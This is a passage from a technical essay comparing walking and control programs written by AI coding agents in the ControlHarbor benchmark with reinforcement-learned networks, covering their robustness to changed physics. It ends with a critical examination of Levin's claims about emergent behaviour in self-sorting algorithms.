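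Gradient-trained controllers can also use a language model's knowledge. In *ProDVI* (2026), a language model writes a rough simulator of the task, and a network trains on the simulator's output before it starts on the real task. The network then needed fewer steps in the real environment, even though the simulators weren't accurate. Counting only those steps leaves out the language model's contribution and makes the learning method look more efficient than it is.

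### Which route produced these controllers?

Weng's controllers are closest to the hand-written route. The agent worked on one program at a time and looked for the cause of each failure, as an engineer would. It also kept changes that raised the score and dropped the others. This resembles evolution, but human programmers do it too. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve belong to the evolutionary route because they use populations, scores and selection. Code to Control uses both routes for its walking robots, with written formulas and weights found by random search. Gradient training produced the language model in every case, but it didn't adjust the controllers.

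Some systems combine writing, evolution and training. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) evolved the rule by which a network learns. A language model wrote new versions of the rule, and each version then trained networks on five tasks by gradient descent. Testing one version took 25 complete training runs, and each generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. The researchers banned several standard learning mechanisms during the search so that the model couldn't just copy a known method.

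When inferring a controller's limits from the effort behind it, how the method used its trials matters more than whether the controller was hand-written, evolved or trained. A search that only ranks candidates gets a few bits of information from each trial. An agent that reads a log or watches a video can learn much more from a single trial, including why the controller failed. In Breakout, for example, the video showed the repeating path that the score alone could not reveal.

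## Written and trained walkers when the physics changes

Weng's Ant controller never ran with a heavier body or weaker motors. *ControlHarbor*, a benchmark that Jieqiang Wei and colleagues released in November 2026, tests controllers under such changes. It grades agent-written programs and trained networks on the same simulated bodies with the same pass mark.

### One test for both kinds of controller

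The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 simulated systems. The systems include a pendulum, a robot arm, a lunar lander, a line of 20 vehicles with delayed and noisy sensors, and three bodies from the MuJoCo simulator (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid). In each session, a coding agent had one hour to write a single Python file that turns measurements into actions. It could not use neural networks, gradient-based training or the internet. It could test drafts on five visible random seeds and use a tool to tune constants. A separate program then graded the file on seeds the agent had not seen, 40 of them for the three MuJoCo bodies. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran 330 sessions in total.

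The tasks for these bodies have four levels. The humanoid has to stay upright, move forward 3 metres, cover 8 metres, or cover 15. A task sets one level k and a set Θ of versions of the body, such as the normal one and one with weaker motors. A controller π passes if:

Pr[π reaches level k on version θ] ≥ 0.9, for every θ in Θ

J(π) ≥ 0.9 × J(π_RL)

The probability is over random seeds, J is the average return on the normal body, and π_RL is the trained network. In words, the controller must succeed on at least 90% of seeds on each version separately. Where the task also sets a return, the controller must earn at least 90% of what the trained network earns. (One vehicle task adds a condition that a disturbance must not grow as it travels down the line.)

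Domain randomisation, by contrast, usually maximises the average return over all versions. A controller that succeeds every time on four versions and 60% of the time on a fifth averages 92% success but fails this test.

### Matching the trained networks

For the hopper and the walker, Wei and colleagues used public networks trained with TD3. For the humanoid, they trained their own with SAC for 1.8 million environment steps. The table shows the tasks that required both high speed and 90% of the network's return, on the normal body only.

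| Body | Network's return | Required return | Sessions that passed | Best written return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,532 | 3,179 | 1 of 9 | 3,450 |
| Walker | 4,701 | 4,231 | 3 of 9 | 5,265 |
| Humanoid | 5,579 | 5,020 | 3 of 9 | 6,315 |

The return required of the humanoid is low. In the version that Mania and colleagues used, a humanoid could earn almost as much by standing still. The 15-metre distance was probably the harder requirement, since the SAC network never covered it. Three agent-written controllers passed this test, although the network they were compared with fails it.

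Every session passed on most of the simpler systems, such as the pendulum, the arm and the lunar lander. Over the whole benchmark, successful sessions took a median of 25 minutes and 23 of the agent's own test programs, while unsuccessful ones took 51 minutes and 40 programs. The agents stopped soon after they had a working controller and otherwise kept searching until the hour ran out, so the controllers that took more effort were usually worse.

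### Five visible seeds and forty hidden ones

Of the 115 sessions that failed, 42 had met the 90% mark in the agent's last run on the visible seeds. Five seeds are too few to tell a reliable controller from a lucky one. If a controller fails with probability p, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a perfect score:

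p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five seeds this is 45%, and for forty it is 7.2%.

A controller that works on 80% of seeds has a 33% chance of passing all five visible ones, but only an 8% chance of passing at least 36 of 40. Revising the controller and testing again gives the agent more chances to pass by luck. If it tries five versions of this quality and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes all five visible seeds is 86%.

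Forty seeds also leave some doubt, because a controller that just passes, with 36 of 40, could plausibly fail 21% of the time. The tests with several versions of the body are also strict. A controller that is exactly 90% reliable on each of six versions would reach 36 of 40 on all of them only about 6% of the time, assuming independent results. A score of 35 is therefore weak evidence that a controller is worse than one that passed.

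### Three textbook ways to walk

Every written humanoid controller that matched the network's return used one of three published methods for walking.

The oldest comes from the roboticist Marc Raibert. Raibert (1986), in *Legged Robots*, describes a machine that hopped on one springy leg. The control program treated hopping height, posture and speed as separate problems. The thrust of the leg set the height, and torque at the hip kept the body upright while the foot was on the ground. During each flight, the program controlled speed by choosing where the foot would land. This rule is usually written:

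x_foot = vT/2 + k(v − v_desired)

Here x_foot is how far ahead of the body the foot lands, v is the forward speed, T is the time the foot spends on the ground, and k is a gain. At 2 metres per second and 0.2 seconds of contact, the first term is 20 centimetres. With the foot there, the body slows as it approaches the foot and speeds up by the same amount after passing over it. If the machine is going too fast, the second term moves the foot further forward, which slows the machine. The same three-part control also worked for a two-legged machine that ran at about 15 km/h and for a trotting four-legged one.

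Pratt, Carff and colleagues, in *Capture Point* (2006), calculated where a robot has to step to come to a complete stop after a push. Their simplest model is a point mass that stays at a constant height z on a weightless leg. If x is the horizontal distance between the mass and the foot, and g is gravity:

x″ = (g/z) x

As with the pole on the cart, a lean grows at a rate proportional to its size. The quantity v²/2 − gx²/(2z) stays constant until the next step, and if it is zero, the mass comes to rest above the foot. To stop, the robot must therefore step to the capture point, which is v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass. For a centre of mass 0.9 metres high and moving at 1 metre per second, that is 30 centimetres. If the capture point already lies under the supporting foot, the robot doesn't need to step. If it is out of reach, the robot needs at least two steps.

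The agents' most common choice was SIMBICON, a method for animating simulated characters. Yin, Loken and van de Panne, in *SIMBICON* (2007), move the body through four target poses, two for each step. The first lifts the swinging leg for a fixed time, and the second drives it down until the foot touches the ground. Proportional-derivative control pushes each joint towards its target angle. Without a sense of balance this would soon fall over, so the program controls the torso and the swinging thigh relative to the vertical and corrects the target angle of the swinging hip:

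θ = θ₀ + c_d d + c_v v

θ₀ is the angle in the target pose, d is the horizontal distance from the supporting ankle to the centre of mass, and v is the speed of the centre of mass. With gains of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, a body that is 10 centimetres ahead of the ankle and moving at 1 metre per second swings its leg 0.25 radians further, or about 14 degrees. If c_v/c_d equals √(z/g), the correction is proportional to the distance from the ankle to the capture point, so the two methods are closely related.

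Yin and colleagues set the gains by hand, moving sliders while they watched the simulation. Their three-dimensional character recovered from forward pushes of 340 newtons lasting 0.4 seconds.

### Decades of work in a one-hour session

These methods build on each other. Raibert traced actively balanced machines back to a powered truck that Claude Shannon built in 1951 to balance a pole, and Yin and colleagues credited Raibert's work on foot placement. Schuller et al. (2026) discuss capture-point methods as a current approach to humanoid walking. The agents had no internet access, so they must have learned these methods in pretraining, which the one-hour limit excludes.

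In 199 sessions on the three MuJoCo bodies, agents wrote 71 SIMBICON controllers, of which 43 passed. Raibert's foot placement passed in 20 of 42 sessions and capture-point walking in 4 of 7. All 14 attempts at model predictive control failed because they ran out of grading time. Wei and colleagues say that no submitted controller fell outside the known families, but they label two of the best hopper controllers "other".

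To measure the value of inherited knowledge, they also started the agent in some sessions with a controller that had passed the level below in another session. This raised the number of passes from 4 of 9 to 7 of 8 on the 8-metre humanoid task, and from 2 of 10 to 7 of 9 on the 15-metre task. The time limit was the same with or without the inherited controller, so the results of an hour's work can depend heavily on what the agent inherits.

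### Changing the body

Most of the winning hopper and walker controllers were linear rules with a clock for the gait and didn't use these walking methods. The agents found the gains with search programs they had written themselves, such as CMA-ES or random search. The rules resemble those of Mania and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues retested the successful controllers on 16 seeds with five changes. The table shows how often each controller still moved forward 3 metres without falling. The last two controllers come from a separate task with robustness as a goal.

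| Controller | Return | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% stronger | Push of 75 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, linear rule | 3,450 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Walker, linear rule | 5,265 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON | 6,315 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Humanoid, foot placement | 6,228 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
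| Humanoid, capture point | 6,125 | 100% | 88% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON for robustness | 6,027 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Humanoid, SIMBICON for robustness | 5,624 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Seventeen controllers written without a request for robustness matched a network's return. This count includes sessions without the tuning tool and a few from an earlier round. Sixteen of the 17 failed on every seed when the motors were weaker. One likely reason is that a fast gait, like the fastest drone trajectory, uses most of the available power and leaves little for corrections.

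The source inference is mostly correct here. Robustness was not a goal for any of the controllers, and most of them lacked it. But the inference would have been wrong about the capture-point walker, which coped with a heavier torso on every seed.

Wei and colleagues' figures suggest that the best of the searched linear rules were more brittle than the networks they matched, although the researchers describe the rules as equally brittle. The hopper network survived one of the four changes on every seed and another on 62% of seeds, while the best linear rule survived none. For the walker network, the only failure they list is with weaker motors.

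### Asking for robustness

In another humanoid task, the controller had to cover 8 metres, earn a return of at least 5,020 and cope with five changed versions of the body. Two of nine sessions passed, both with SIMBICON. A SAC network trained on varied physics and pushes failed. It covered the distance on 58% to 95% of seeds, depending on the version of the body.

This doesn't show that a trained network can't pass. Wei and colleagues kept only the changes that their ordinary SAC network survived on at least 90% of seeds, so the network passes by construction. However, the two SIMBICON controllers survived weaker motors on at least 94% of seeds in the repeat test, while the ordinary network survived them on only 62.5% in the main test.

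The speed requirement also differed. The brittle SIMBICON controller had to cover 15 metres and the robust ones only 8, so part of their robustness could come from walking more slowly. An older SIMBICON controller for the two-legged walker fits this explanation, since it earned only 69% of the TD3 network's return but survived all four changes on every seed.

Under pushes of 100 newtons, the result was reversed. No written controller passed in nine sessions, and the best stayed up and moved forward on 27 of 40 seeds. A second SAC network did so on 38. Its training included sensor noise and delayed commands as well as pushes and varied physics. Under noise and delay, it walked at only 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second. When the task combined pushes, changed physics, noise and delay, no controller passed. On the version that was hardest for each controller, this network succeeded on 35 seeds and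 the best written controller on 33.

The failures don't show that 100 newtons is beyond SIMBICON, which withstood much larger forces in 2007, though on a different body in a different simulator. They also don't show how much an agent could achieve with more than an hour or with someone else's controller to start from.

### Limits of the comparison

All three language models come from Anthropic. An earlier round included models from other companies, but it used different software and mostly one session per task. Even in the main round, each model had only about three sessions per task, so "2 of 9" is a very rough estimate of how often agents succeed.

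The evidence on trained controllers is even more limited. Each network is one checkpoint from one training run, and Mania and colleagues found, using 100 seeds, that results can vary a great deal between runs. On the hopper, a network trained on varied physics passed none of the tests after one million steps or after two million, while agents passed the robustness task in six of nine sessions. Better settings or longer training might have closed that gap.

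The instructions also listed the changes to the physics, and the agents could test their drafts under those changes on the visible seeds. The benchmark therefore measures robustness to announced changes in a simulator, and it includes no test on a physical robot.

### Route or specification?

The two kinds of SIMBICON controller are the best evidence that brittleness depends on what the task requires. They were made with the same method, models and one-hour limit, but one failed under almost every change while the others kept working under nearly all of them.

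Research on SIMBICON suggested the same thing long before coding agents existed. According to *Scalable closed-form trajectories for periodic and non-periodic human-like walking* (2018), Wang and colleagues later optimised the method's free parameters. In *Optimizing Walking Controllers for Uncertain Inputs and Environments* (2010), Wang, Fleet and Hertzmann maximised the average return over random disturbances. Without disturbances, the optimised walk was relaxed. In gusty wind it had a wider stance, and on slippery ground with unreliable muscles it was cautious, with arms held out for balance.

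A car-racing experiment tests the question more directly, because it changes the score and keeps the route the same. Earlier researchers had found that short programs could drive on new tracks where trained networks crashed. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs did better simply because they drove more slowly. The networks' reward at each step was:

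βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the middle of the track. The first term rewards speed along the track, and the other two penalise drifting off course. With β = 1, the networks finished the training track in 54 seconds, faster than the program's 61, but all of them crashed on two new tracks. With β = 0.5, they took 77 seconds, but 76% of them completed one new track and 69% completed the other. These percentages exclude the 17 of 30 networks that never learned to finish the training track, so the cautious reward helped networks generalise but did not make them easier to train.

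A network's inputs also affect how well it handles larger grids. Rajabpour and colleagues gave networks the same few observations that the programs used, plus the previous action. On four of five grid-world tasks, these networks scored perfectly on grids far larger than the ones they trained on. Networks that saw the whole small grid had scored almost nothing on the large ones.

In other robot experiments, trained controllers were more robust than designed ones. *MOBIUS* (2025) reports that on a two-legged climbing robot, a trained network withstood disturbances of up to 0.25 metres per second, while a model-based controller failed at about 0.05. In *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025), a small physical humanoid with a trained network walked on synthetic grass, foam and concrete, but with model predictive control it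 was reliable only on the grass.

In *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026), a trained network and a model-based controller performed similarly, surviving 54% and 50% of a set of disturbances. A combination of learned movements and model-based control survived 77%. According to the paper, a network's robustness depends strongly on its training objective and on the disturbances used in training, so the 54% isn't a limit for trained networks.

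Textbook knowledge can also enter training through the reward. *CLF-RL* (2025) rewards a network for following reference movements from standard models of walking and for reducing its errors in a way that control theory associates with stability. A physical robot controlled by one of these networks walked almost as well with up to 3.55 kilograms in a backpack as without it.

The specification therefore seems to explain more of the brittleness than the route does, but the same specification can be easier to meet by one route than by another. A coding agent can read a list of physical changes and choose a slow, stable textbook design. Before a network can learn from that list, somebody has to translate it into a reward and a range of training conditions, and that translation failed for the hopper.

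## Sorting algorithms with behaviour nobody programmed

Most of the walkers written without a request for robustness fell when the physics changed, as the source inference predicts. A study of much simpler programs seems to contradict that inference. *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis* (Zhang, Goldstein and Levin, 2024), later published in *Adaptive Behavior*, reports that three short programs most computer science students learn showed abilities that nobody had put into them.

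Bubble sort, insertion sort and selection sort all put a list of numbers in order. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Insertion sort takes the next number and moves it left through the part already sorted until it fits. Selection sort finds the smallest remaining number and puts it in the next place. A sorting rule is a controller in the broad sense, because it turns a measurement (which of two numbers is larger) into an action (a swap). The biologist Michael Levin's study uses sorting as a model of how an embryo gets its organs into the right order from head to tail.

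### A rule for every number

Normally one program sees the whole list and makes every swap. Zhang and colleagues instead gave each number its own copy of a rule:

- Under the bubble rule, a number moves left if it is smaller than its left neighbour, and right if it is larger than its right neighbour.
- Under the insertion rule, a number moves left past a larger neighbour, but only when everything to its left is in order.
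- Under the selection rule, each number has a target position, which is at first the far left. If the number is smaller than the one in that position, the two swap. If not, the target shifts one place to the right.

The researchers also made some numbers stuck. A movable stuck number never starts a swap, but other numbers can swap with it. An immovable one never moves. The rules have no step for handling a failed swap. Most of the results are averages over 100 runs with lists of 100 numbers.

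For example, suppose that all the numbers in a list of six follow the bubble rule, and that the 1 cannot start a move but can be moved by the others.

| Swap | List afterwards | Numbers smaller than their left neighbour | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 5 1 4 3 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 and 1 | 2 1 5 4 3 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 2 5 4 3 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 2 4 5 3 6 | 1 | 2 |
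| 5 and 3 | 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 and 3 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 0 | 0 |

The 1 reaches the left end because the 5 and the 2 swap with it. If the 1 were immovable, no number could get past it, and the list would stop at 2 5 1 3 4 6.

### Tolerance of stuck numbers

Zhang and colleagues counted an error for each number that was still smaller than its left neighbour at the end. The self-sorting lists had fewer errors than lists sorted by the usual programs, with either kind of stuck number. The table shows the average error count for two of the rules.

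| Stuck numbers | Bubble, movable | Selection, movable | Bubble, immovable | Selection, immovable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.24 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 4.36 | 3.72 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 13.24 | 5.37 | 2.91 |

Some of these results follow from the rules by a short calculation. Under the bubble rule, an immovable number is a wall, and the numbers on each side of it sort themselves separately. The largest number on the left therefore ends up next to the wall. If there are k numbers on the left, the stuck number is larger than all of them with probability 1/(k + 1), and otherwise there is an error at that point. Averaged over all 100 positions, the probability of an error is:

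1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/100 = 0.948

The same figure applies to the right of the stuck number, so the expected total is 1.90 errors, and the measured value was 1.91. The same reasoning gives 3.67 errors for two stuck numbers and 5.35 for three. Under the selection rule, other numbers can move past a stuck number, so each stuck number causes only about one error, because it is itself in the wrong place.

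The reported average for three movable stuck numbers under the bubble rule is 2.64 errors, but the rules as the study describes them allow at most two. In a finished list, an error can remain only where two stuck numbers stand side by side, because any other number would still swap, and three stuck numbers form at most two such pairs. Either the program differed from its description or some runs stopped too early.

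The usual programs do worse partly because they keep track of which part of the list is finished, and a failed swap makes that record wrong. Under the bubble rule, each number's moves depend only on the current state of the list. This is feedback in the engineer's sense, because the rule compares each number with its neighbours again after every swap, although Zhang and colleagues describe their rules as "purely open-loop with no feedback".

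### Losing order on the way to a better one

In the example, the first swap raised the number of errors from two to three before the list improved. Zhang and colleagues call this "delayed gratification", the ability to move away from a goal temporarily to gain more later. They took the idea from the psychologist William James. He contrasted Romeo, who would find a way around a wall to reach Juliet, with magnets, which never move around a piece of wood between them.

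Zhang and colleagues use an index that compares each loss of order with the gain that follows. For the bubble rule, it rose from 0.24 with no stuck numbers to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. It rose from 1.10 to 1.19 for the insertion rule and showed no clear trend for the selection rule. They argue that a random walk would also move backwards at times, but that the increase shows a response to obstacles. The scale of the index is unclear. They describe it as the gain divided by the loss, which should usually be at least 1 in a list that ends up in order, but every value for the bubble rule is below 1.

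The backward steps also occur when nothing is stuck. In the example, the 5 would have swapped with the 1 in either case. These steps count as backward because the study measures order by comparing each number only with its neighbour. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs in the wrong order, however far apart the two numbers are, and this count falls at every step. It always falls under the bubble and insertion rules, because swapping two neighbours doesn't change the order of any other pair. A selection swap that moves the smaller number left also lowers the count, so by this measure the list never moves away from its goal, with or without stuck numbers.

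A stuck number changes the order of swaps, which could be enough to change how often the first measure gets worse. An immovable number under the bubble rule is the closest case to James's piece of wood. There the numbers behave like the magnets, lining up on each side of the obstacle and staying there.

### Clusters of numbers with the same rule

Giving each number its own rule also allows one list to mix rules. Zhang and colleagues assigned the rules at random, and every mixture still sorted the list. They then measured how often neighbours followed the same rule. With two rules, this share starts at about 50% by chance and ends there too, because the final order depends only on the numbers. It rose in between, although the rules cannot detect which rule a number or its neighbour follows.

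As a control, the researchers ran lists in which two labels stood for the same rule. In another test, they used only the values 1 to 10, each repeated ten times. The table shows the highest share of matching neighbours.

| Mixture | Control | Mixed rules | Mixed rules, repeated values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble and selection | 65% | 72% | 69% |
| Bubble and insertion | 61% | 65% | 63% |
| Insertion and selection | 57% | 69% | 71% |

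The mixed lists rose 15 to 22 percentage points above 50%, but only 4 to 12 points above the control. The control figures are above 50% probably because they record the highest point of a curve that fluctuates by chance. The difference from the control is still statistically clear over 100 runs, but its size is uncertain because a caption in the same paper puts the control at about 50% and the mixed lists at about 60%. A mixture of all three rules reportedly also started at 50%, although chance would give about 33%.

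Zhang and colleagues first suspected that the clusters came from differences in speed. Lists that used only the selection rule needed about 1,096 swaps, against 2,449 for the bubble rule and 2,483 for the insertion rule. A low number that follows the selection rule can jump to the left end in one swap, while one that follows the bubble rule moves one place at a time. The fast numbers therefore collect in one part of the list early in the run.

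A difference in speed alone can produce clusters. Suppose the fast type makes up a share p of one half of the list and 1 − p of the other. Two neighbours are then of the same type with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 0.8, this is 68%, about what the study measured, even with no attraction between numbers of the same type. The bubble and insertion rules need about the same number of swaps but make them at different times, because a number following the insertion rule cannot move until everything to its left is in order.

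The test with repeated values supports this explanation. Equal numbers never swap, so they keep the order in which they arrived, and clusters can last. Clustering was strongest at the end of the run in both mixtures that included the fast selection rule. In the mixture of bubble and insertion, it peaked 13% of the way through. Zhang and colleagues accept that speed may explain the clusters, but they also write that such behaviour can "aim for" a specific value, such as 69%. They define a goal as a state that a system can reach despite a range of challenges, yet they never pushed the clustering above or below 69% to see whether it would return.

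### What a null model would have to show

A null model keeps everything about an experiment except the supposed ability. To test clustering this way, every number could follow the bubble rule, with half of them given fewer turns to move. If the fast and slow numbers separated as much as numbers following different rules did, a difference in speed would be enough to explain the clustering. The study's control can't show this, because its two labelled groups moved equally fast.

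A test for delayed gratification could use a program that swaps randomly chosen neighbours if they are in the wrong order and neither is stuck. The bubble rule already does something close to this, so any backtracking the program showed would not require a strategy. Neither test seems to have been published.

Replications so far are informal. *Context Completes the Rule* (2025) rebuilds the self-sorting list with 20 numbers and reports that the list still got sorted when 15% of the swaps failed. It shows single runs and doesn't measure clustering. *Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, a web page by someone outside Levin's group, lets visitors watch lists with stuck numbers and mixed rules. *Truth Bubbles* applies the same analysis to another sorting method and suggests that the apparent pursuit of goals may simply reflect the mathematics of efficient algorithms.

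The most direct criticism is a 2026 forum post by vladiim, *Has anyone critically examined Michael Levin's sorting algorithm claims?*, which draws on the podcaster Brett Hall. In it, vladiim argues that giving every number its own rule creates a new algorithm, so the results show little about the original ones, and adds that researchers have known since John Conway's Game of Life (1970) that simple local rules can produce complex patterns. The objection about new algorithms is fair for the clustering result, which can't occur in the usual programs, but weaker for delayed gratification, which Zhang and colleagues also measured in those programs.

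### Levin's question about the cost

Levin treats the sorting lists as the simplest case of a wider puzzle. His laboratory makes xenobots, small moving bodies that form when researchers take cells out of a frog embryo. They push loose cells into piles, which develop into new xenobots. In the talk *Intrinsic motivation in evolved, engineered, and hybrid systems*, Levin says that evolution did the computation needed to design a frog over a very long time, and asks when the computation for the xenobot was done, since nothing had ever selected for xenobots. In another talk, *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence*, he calls this "a kind of free compute".

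Levin accepts that the sorting results are consistent with the code, but says neither the code nor its history predicts or explains them. He also rejects "emergence" as an answer, because he thinks calling a result emergent only means that it surprised us. He proposes instead that such patterns belong to an ordered space, like the one many mathematicians believe they are exploring, and that machines and living bodies give access to it. The preprint *Ingressing Minds* sketches this framework.

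One of Levin's examples is a triangle. Once evolution has fixed two of its angles, it doesn't have to evolve the third. This is a good example, but it also suggests a simpler account, that the third angle follows from the first two. The 1.90 errors follow from the bubble rule in the same way. Levin is right that nobody has a general method for finding such consequences in advance, but in this case ordinary probability theory was enough.

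Levin has also suggested that numbers might "prefer" neighbours with the same rule because such neighbours are more predictable. He put this to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose theory describes living things as minimising surprise. In *Karl Friston, Adam Goldstein, and Michael Levin discuss active inference and algorithms*, Friston answers that we may describe a self-organising system in terms of purposes and inference, but don't need to do so to simulate it. If that description is optional, the fact that it fits can't show that the numbers have preferences.

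### Unintended, unpredicted and uncaused

"Nobody programmed it" can mean three things. One is that no designer aimed at the behaviour. Both the clusters and the tolerance of stuck numbers are unintended in this sense, at least in the original algorithms. Turing's reply to Lovelace already allowed for such cases. The tolerance is also useful, so it is a counterexample to the source inference. It is a mild one because it uses the same comparisons and swaps as ordinary sorting, just as the rule for balancing a short pole also balances a somewhat longer one. Clustering is weaker evidence because nobody had set it as a task.

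Behaviour is unpredicted if nobody worked it out beforehand, which depends on who tried to predict it and how hard they tried. The average of 1.91 errors may have been a surprise when the program first ran, but anyone can now calculate it almost exactly for the same program.

*A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, a post from Levin's account mlevin77, uses a test in which A causes B if changing A would have changed B. By that test the code causes the clustering, because the excess over the control disappears when all the numbers follow the same rule. The post argues that mathematical patterns pass the test too, but an experimenter can't change arithmetic the way they can change a sorting rule.

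The rules alone may not fix the exact sequence of swaps, because each number ran as a separate thread and the computer's operating system normally decides which thread runs next. Thompson's circuit is a stronger example of behaviour with causes outside the design, because its unconnected cells worked through physical effects that the logic diagram leaves out. Zhang and colleagues don't claim anything like that for their lists. They write, "There is no magic here, of course," and add that everything that happens is a consequence of the rules.

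This also answers part of Levin's question about the computational effort. The computer does the computation that produces the clusters while it sorts the list, so none of it has to be done beforehand. Any rule will have some side effects, and these need no extra design or search if it doesn't matter what they are. But to get a particular side effect, such as 90% of neighbours matching halfway through the run, someone would have to design a rule that produces it or search for one.
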